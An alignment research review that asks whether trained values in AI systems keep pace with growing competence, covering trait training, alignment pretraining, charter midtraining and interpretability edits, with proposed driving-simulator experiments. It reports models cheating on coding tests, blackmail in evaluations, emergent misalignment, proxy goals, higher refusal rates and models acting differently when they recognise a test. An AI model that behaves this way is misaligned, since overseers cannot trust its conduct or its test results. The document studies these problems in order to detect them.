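Good conduct can spread as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields. They then used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One received OpenAI's standard training data. The other received that data with 5 per cent replaced by the trait conversations, and they rewarded answers that showed the traits.

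The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently by other researchers, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Its scores on science questions and software engineering also rose, so its conduct improved without a loss of ability.

Several further runs help to explain the result:

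| What the 5 per cent contained | Result compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Trait conversations from health only | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average |
| Trait conversations from every field except health and science | Still better on health and mental-health tests |
| Conversations from all fields, rewarded only for general helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 representative tests |

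The health-only model came to cheat less on impossible coding problems, and its score for honest behaviour rose from 13.6 to 40 per cent. The run with the helpfulness reward matters most for the argument about values because it used the same conversations as the main experiment. Seeing difficult moral situations therefore wasn't enough, and the reward for handling them well made the difference.

The trait-trained model improved partly by refusing more often. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2 per cent for the other model, and 2.7 against 1.5 per cent in everyday chat. But when neither model refused, the trait-trained one still did better on 19 of 20 tests. On the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, it improved by only 3.6 points on average, which suggests smaller gains in ordinary use, though these tests may also differ in difficulty.

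The tests may have been less unfamiliar than they look, since the same concerns about AI inspired both the traits and many of the tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies lie behind many kinds of good conduct. Many of the tests are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't easily repeat the whole experiment.

The traits also held up fairly well against harmful prompts and fine-tuning. Prompts that told the models to act as a bad medical adviser cut the standard model's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trait-trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues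 say they can't yet separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

OpenAI's researchers have thus seen training on bad health advice lead to malice in other fields, and training on good health advice lead to honesty. This is good evidence that a network's conduct in one field is linked to its conduct in others. That link supports the case for shared systems only when developers reward the right thing. A reward that slightly favours flattery could also affect conduct in other fields, and a developer who tested the model only in the field it was trained in would miss most of the damage.

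### Stories about well-behaved AI

Developers have also tried to instil values earlier, by pretraining a network on text about them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1 per cent synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. A model trained without these documents chose the misaligned option in 45 per cent of multiple-choice scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained with them. On scenarios for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

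In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a network into an assistant. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, about 340 million tokens (words and parts of words). Another was trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped the stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning through imitation and reinforcement learning, without safety training. They ended up with similar general ability.

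On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. In five of seven chat tests, the copy that had read about good AI and the copy that had read about bad AI behaved about equally well. The first was less willing to blackmail someone, but the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the copies acted as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, all three had similar average scores.

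OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Both copies trained on documents about AI did at least as well in the chat tests as the copy trained on no extra documents, perhaps because any discussion of AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent in the network. If so, the documents had a wider effect on the network, but not by passing on the values they described.

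#### A charter that the model can recite

A model can also keep its knowledge of a value but lose the tendency to act on it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns trading ships to routes. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open language model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the most profitable ship was also the one the charter favoured. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

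Replacing 164 of those assignments (2 per cent) with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. As in CoinRun, a few training examples in which two motives clearly conflicted affected behaviour more than many in which they agreed.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether training on some rules carries over to others by fine-tuning models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules and testing them on the other two. Reading about the charter, including those two rules, raised GLM's success on them from 19 to 53 per cent, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26 to 37 per cent. Both models followed the five fine-tuned rules almost perfectly, with or without the reading. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted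 the charter in its reasoning but still chose the profitable ship.

### Spread across topics and survival as ability grows

Emergent misalignment and the health-only experiment show values spreading across topics. In both, researchers changed a model's conduct in one field and tested it in others, at roughly the same level of ability. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that values which work at one level of ability will stop working at a much higher one. If a self-driving taxi learns to be careful near schools and is then careful near hospitals, its values have spread to a new setting, but they haven't been tested at a higher level of ability. After years of further training, the taxi may find routes that nobody has thought of, and its care for children may or may not still influence which ones it takes.

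Trained values are harder to preserve in one respect when one network does everything. A firm with a separate scoring head can freeze or refit it while the rest of the system improves. With a single network, training for skill adjusts the weights that also hold the system's tendencies, so it can unintentionally change how the car behaves.

Values may also receive less training than competence does. Developers have generally taught models when to refuse in fewer domains than pretraining has made them competent in. For example, Tice and colleagues describe the safety data for the open model OLMo 3 as focused on misuse, such as toxicity and dangerous capabilities, whereas their own documents covered deception and power-seeking.

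OpenAI's midtraining study comes closer to testing whether values survive gains in ability, because the models read about good or bad conduct before they gained much of their reasoning ability. The specific values that the researchers tried to instil mostly faded, with little difference left on the chat tests between models trained on good and bad documents. But all three copies behaved better on most of those tests as reinforcement learning went on, although it rewarded only correct reasoning. Defenders of shared systems would welcome this joint improvement in skill and conduct, but the models may also have become better at recognizing tests, which OpenAI did not rule out.

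Tice and colleagues' models retained more from their earlier training text. After further training on conversations and preferences, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for an ordinary model. However, the further training mainly turned small pretrained networks into assistants, and the test used the multiple-choice format in which OpenAI also found an effect.

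Comparing successive models doesn't settle the matter either. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, as the models became much more capable. But OpenAI trained each model anew, so the trend shows that its methods kept working and gives little evidence about whether values already in a network would have lasted.

In the beneficial-trait study, too, the rewards for good conduct continued for as long as the model was gaining ability, which is the close supervision optimists have in mind. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to the traits if OpenAI removed the 5 per cent that rewarded and corrected them and continued with the rest.

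## Experiments that would tell the configurations apart

If OpenAI removed that 5 per cent, kept training the model for skill and saw its conduct get worse, competence would have outrun values, but the cause would still be unclear. The model's new abilities might have led it into situations that its unchanged values didn't cover. Or training might have aimed its values at a slightly wrong target, and the error began to matter once the model had the new abilities. Developers could address outdated values by connecting them more closely to the world model, but if the values were aimed at the wrong target, this would only make the evaluator more effective at pursuing it.

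The taxi firm faces the same uncertainty, since its training data can't show whether a car scores crash risk or passengers' nervousness. There are three hypotheses about a car's evaluator:

- Fixed evaluator: it stays as it was while the world model improves.
- Intended concept: it draws on the shared world model and scores crash risk.
- Proxy: it draws on the shared world model and scores passengers' nervousness.

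| Test | Fixed evaluator | Intended concept | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the internal feature for crash risk on one road | Score stays the same | Score falls | Score stays the same |
| Raise the internal feature for nervousness on one road | Score stays the same | Score stays the same | Score falls |
| Improve the world model but keep the old ratings | Only competence improves | Competence and valuation improve | Valuation improves where risk and nervousness agree and gets worse where they don't |
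| Teach the car about a danger that passengers can't see | Score stays the same | Score falls | Score stays the same |
| Teach the car that passengers have come to fear a safe tunnel | Score stays the same | Score stays the same | Score falls |
| Offer a calm but dangerous road and a frightening but safe one | Choice depends on what the evaluator first learned | Car takes the safe road | Car takes the calm road |
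| Search more options, before and after improving the world model | A better world model doesn't narrow the gap between score and true safety | A better world model narrows the gap towards zero | A better world model narrows the gap only partly |

Real systems may combine these configurations, and some of these tests cannot distinguish between two of the hypotheses. If a system has no separate scoring head, researchers can use its choices between two options, or its ratings of them, as the valuation.

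### Changing one feature

Suppose the car's shared layers contain a feature for crash risk, which the planner uses to predict delays. Researchers raise that feature for one road and change nothing else. The planner should then propose the road less often, and the researchers check whether the road's score also falls. A fixed rule based on travel time would also lower the score if the predicted delay rose, so they have to compare roads with the same predicted travel time. They then repeat the test with the feature for nervousness.

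Even if a probe can read crash risk from the shared layers, the score may not depend on it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

Their own experiment gives an example of stronger evidence. They gave Qwen3 language models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". By then, some internal features already represented the word "accountant". When the researchers set those features to zero, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to do so. When they multiplied the features by five in models that had failed, "an" became much more likely. Multiplying random features didn't help. The edits made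 almost no difference where the right answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network that had learned, without an explicit world model, to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. They then built levels with a short path and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the network's activity to make it plan the long path. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 90 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent when they added random directions. A similar edit to the planned path of a box worked 56 to 81 per cent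 of the time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a network of the same type stores its plan in particular channels, each representing movement in one direction. Directly editing the agent-movement channels produced the intended move in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for editing along a probe's direction. For box movements, the figures were 86 and 82.5 per cent. They think the probes had partly relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

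These channels may also help evaluate plans. Positive activity spreads from the targets, negative activity spreads back from obstacles, and the path with the strongest activity suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the channels, but they didn't test this. Testing it would complete the experiment, since the network computes its move and its value estimate from the same final layer. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so if an edit makes the plan ten steps longer, the critic's estimate should fall by roughly one point if it depends on the plan and stay the same if it doesn't.

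#### Choices and ratings in language models

In at least one case, a single edit to a language model changed both its choices and its valuations. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an internal direction that predicts which of two tasks a model will choose. Adding this direction shifted the model's choices by about 17 per cent on borderline tasks and moved its stated ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". This is evidence that choosing and rating draw on some of the same features, though it doesn't show whether those features represent anything the developers intended.

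*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger control from adding such a direction to one task's description and subtracting it from the other's. This worked about as well when one task was harmful, and a random direction had no effect. The edits changed preferences most effectively at layer 23 of the network, but the probe used to read preferences generalized best at layer 32.

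The direction that best separates cases can work poorly for steering a model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions, for example about the format of an answer. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases raised the main measure of success only from 0.132 to 0.156, and made the model refuse or repeat itself. Steering with the average of four separate probes raised the measure to 0.530. An experimenter who tried only the best-separating direction might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the information.

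Edits can mislead in the other direction by doing general damage. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for neurons whose activity predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Setting the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 to 37 per cent, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons did no harm. Recall of facts changed by less than four points on each of two tests. These neurons look like an internal evaluator that reasoning depends on. But Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, because some of the neurons may just have unusually large activity, and removing them could disrupt reasoning whatever they represent. "Value" in their study also means the chance of a correct answer, which is closer to confidence than to a system's goals. Small edits that strengthen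 and weaken the feature would be more convincing, especially if the score rose and fell with it while other abilities stayed intact.

### Improving only the world model

The clearest prediction from the case for shared systems concerns a system that learns more about the world but gets no new feedback about values. To test this prediction, researchers could enlarge the world model or pretrain it further, refit the scoring head to the old ratings, and measure skill and valuation on the same unfamiliar tasks. Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Malik and colleagues built reward models on larger networks using the same preference data, but didn't measure how well those networks could perform the tasks they judged. OpenAI's midtraining study tracked conduct as reasoning improved, but the reinforcement learning that improved reasoning could also have changed the values.

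Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come at the problem from another side. When a capable model fails, it might be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it might not be pursuing any goal consistently. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model can reduce both bias and variance and still become more incoherent by this measure. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 while variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the total error drops by three quarters, but error-incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

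In their most relevant experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then continued from its own predictions. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Because they compared finished networks, "faster" refers to improvement with size.

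That is nearly the opposite of competence outrunning values. But every training example came from an optimizer with exactly the right goal, so there was no misleading proxy to learn. The result suggests that when designers can demonstrate a goal perfectly, keeping to it may be harder than learning it. Hägele and colleagues don't claim more than this. They divide bias itself into two parts, how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers wanted. They worry that the second part would come to dominate in capable models with badly specified objectives. The taxi that scores nervousness would be an example of such a model.

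In their experiments with language models, errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions as Qwen3 models got larger, but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Errors also became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Repeated sampling is useful for all the tests in this section. A car that chooses the dangerous road once may have made a random mistake, but a car that chooses it 29 times out of 30 has a consistent preference or misunderstanding. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. They also found that averaging over several answers reduced variance and left bias unchanged, so averaging many scores should make a proxy easier to detect.

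### Teaching a new fact

Suppose engineers further train the car's world model on reports that the crash barrier on a mountain road has rusted through. Passengers can't see the rust, so if the car's score for the road falls, the evaluator is probably using crash risk. The engineers could also train the world model on reports that a popular film has made people afraid of a safe tunnel. An evaluator that scores nervousness would lower the tunnel's score, and the other two kinds wouldn't.

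Researchers first have to check that the car learned the fact about the barrier, for example by asking it to predict crashes on the mountain road. They should also train the fact into the world model instead of stating it in a prompt, because a separate reward model that reads the prompt could respond to the fact even if it shared nothing else with the planner.

A test like this also helps show whether a probe detects how the model evaluates a task or only what the task is about. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that a probe that seems to detect preferences may only detect that a task is about mathematics, which the model happens to prefer. If the preference changes, such a probe should stop working, while an evaluative one should follow the change. Prompts such as "You hate cheese" moved the model's choices and the probe's scores together, which supports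 the evaluative reading. But such a prompt tells the model what to prefer. A better test for shared knowledge would be to take a model that likes to suggest cheese recipes, teach it that a particular customer has a dangerous milk allergy, and see whether its valuation of those recipes falls without an instruction to avoid them.

### Separating the concept from the proxy

Researchers also have to build cases where the intended concept and the proxy differ, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. The taxi needs several kinds of these cases, because a car that avoids blind bends might have learned about crash risk or might have learned only to avoid bends. The test should also include icy bridges that look dry and steep roads that feel alarming but have no record of crashes.

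These experiments should measure skill and values on the same cases. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those used in training, where the coin was usually at the end, but counted how often agents ran past the coin on levels where it had moved. A direct comparison would need both counts from the levels with moved coins, since some of those coins may have been harder to reach.

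These cases alone can't identify a fixed evaluator, because it might have learned either concept. Repeating the test after the world model improves would help, since a fixed evaluator should make the same choices as before.

### Searching harder

Researchers can test whether the evaluator's scores stay accurate as the planner searches more by having it compare ten options, then a hundred, then a thousand. Each time, they record the evaluator's score for the winning option and that option's true value, as in the best-of-n experiments. The true value has to come from a source that doesn't share the evaluator's errors, such as recorded crashes.

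We can learn more from how the gap between the two changes when the world model improves than from a growing gap alone, which doesn't show which hypothesis is right. The table shows the winner's average score minus its average true value in the earlier calculation, which had a thousand options and a correlation of 0.3 between the proxy and true value.

| Evaluator | Original world model | World model that halves the errors | World model that removes them |
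|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, scores true value | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Shared, scores true value | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shared, scores the proxy | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

With a perfect world model, the proxy evaluator leaves the same gap as the fixed one, so a single measurement of the gap at that point couldn't distinguish them. An independent measure of nervousness could, because only the proxy evaluator's score would match it exactly.

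If a policy head keeps the search close to familiar moves, as He and colleagues found in MuZero, researchers should also vary how strongly that head guides the search.

### A proposed experiment

Of these experiments, improving the world model while keeping the old ratings most directly tests whether competence outruns values. Researchers could run it in a driving simulator where they set the crash risk of every road and the fears of every simulated passenger.

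1. They pretrain a small world model on video from a few cities and train a planner that uses it.
2. They collect ratings for 10,000 trips in one city where dangerous roads also look dangerous, and fit a scoring head to them.
3. They pretrain the world model further on unrated video from many other cities. The video includes crashes and passengers' reactions, so the model can learn about both risk and fear. They save the model at five points along the way.
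4. At each point, they refit the scoring head to the same 10,000 ratings and have it compare 2,000 pairs of roads in cities that the model has never seen. In half of the pairs, the safer road is also the calmer one. In the other half, the safer road is the more frightening one.

Four further systems would show whether the test works. The first has an evaluator that keeps its own copy of the original world model, so the evaluator is certainly fixed. In the second and third, 200 of the original 10,000 ratings come from trips where risk and fear disagree. Those ratings follow risk in the second system and fear in the third. The fourth gets its extra pretraining on cookery videos, which should teach it nothing about roads. If the third system doesn't behave like a proxy system, the experiment isn't sensitive enough, and its result for the ordinary car means little.

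The numbers below are invented, but they show the pattern each hypothesis predicts for the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the safer road.

| Pairs of roads | Before extra pretraining | After: fixed evaluator | After: intended concept | After: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer road is also calmer | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Safer road is more frightening | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

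The starting figure of 50 per cent assumes that the early world model doesn't yet distinguish risk from fear. Once it does, the refitted head may track either, because the old ratings fit both. The experiment measures which one the head tends to track without further human help.

A clear rise on the pairs where risk and fear agree would count against the fixed-evaluator hypothesis. A rise on the pairs where they disagree would count against the proxy hypothesis, while no rise on those pairs would count against the intended-concept hypothesis if the features had come to represent risk accurately. If the evaluator reached 90 per cent where risk and fear agree but stayed at 50 per cent where they disagree, it would probably be using both, which would count against all three hypotheses.

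With 1,000 pairs of each kind, chance alone could move a figure near 50 per cent by about three points either way. Results could vary much more between training runs, so the researchers should repeat the whole procedure with perhaps ten random seeds. They could also run a simpler version in a video game, using agents with shared and separate encoders like those Garcin and colleagues trained.

### Putting skill and values on one scale

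Comparing the percentage of possible routes a car finds with the percentage of road pairs it ranks correctly can't show whether its competence is ahead of its values, because the two percentages measure different things. If a car scored 95 per cent on routes and 80 per cent on road pairs, a harder set of pairs would lower the second figure without any change in the car.

In the simulator, researchers can express both in the same unit by measuring how much safety each weakness costs. Let V be the true safety of the route the car takes, on a scale where the best route available scores 100. They measure V with the car's own evaluator. They measure it again with a new scoring head that reads the car's own features but has learned from true crash figures in other cities. Finally, they let the simulator score the planner's proposals exactly. The total loss then splits into three parts:

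$$V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{own}}=(V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{exact}})+(V_{\text{exact}}-V_{\text{new head}})+(V_{\text{new head}}-V_{\text{own}})$$

Here is an invented example:

| Why the car's route is worse than the best one | Loss before extra pretraining | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| The planner didn't propose a better route | 20 | 10 |
| The car's features didn't reveal the risk | 20 | 5 |
| The evaluator didn't use what the features revealed | 10 | 25 |
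| Total | 50 | 40 |

The car's routes have become safer, but most of the remaining loss now comes from its evaluator. Competence has outrun values in this car, even though its passengers are better off than before.

The split depends on the order in which researchers replace the parts. It also requires a true value that everyone accepts. A simulator can provide one for crash risk, but not for a fair balance between passengers and residents.

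A system can value the right thing and still choose badly because it misunderstood the situation. A car that doesn't represent the blind bend will take the dangerous road however much weight it gives to safety. Separating out what the features reveal deals with this difficulty too. Hägele and colleagues' bias measure can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a wrong goal either, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may only have a misconception. However, the new scoring head is a kind of probe, so it may extract information that the network could never have used for scoring. Researchers would have to confirm the result by editing the features.

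### Whether the measured valuation guides action

A system's stated or measured preferences may predict little about what it does. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) found that language models have consistent preferences that reliably predict the advice they give but don't consistently affect how well they perform tasks. It found no evidence that preferences affected performance in complex agentic tasks. An experiment that relied on ratings alone could therefore find excellent values in a system whose actions don't reflect them, so researchers should also record what the system does, such as which route the car takes.

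A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. This could make a proxy system look as if it had the intended concept, because a model that optimises for approval is likely to choose the safe road when it predicts that someone will check. Cases built to separate a concept from its proxy are especially easy to recognise as tests, since real roads seldom combine a cheerful view with a rusted barrier.

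Researchers could look for such cases in ordinary driving records instead of inventing them, and compare the model's choices when there are more and fewer signs of a test. The model may treat a situation as a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models do more of their simple planning without writing it down, although even the larger ones they studied seldom planned far ahead. If researchers can find an internal feature that represents being tested, they can suppress it and see whether the model's choices change, which would be a partial check.

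The small networks in the proposed experiment almost certainly couldn't tell that they were being tested, which makes their results easier to interpret. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to large language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI.
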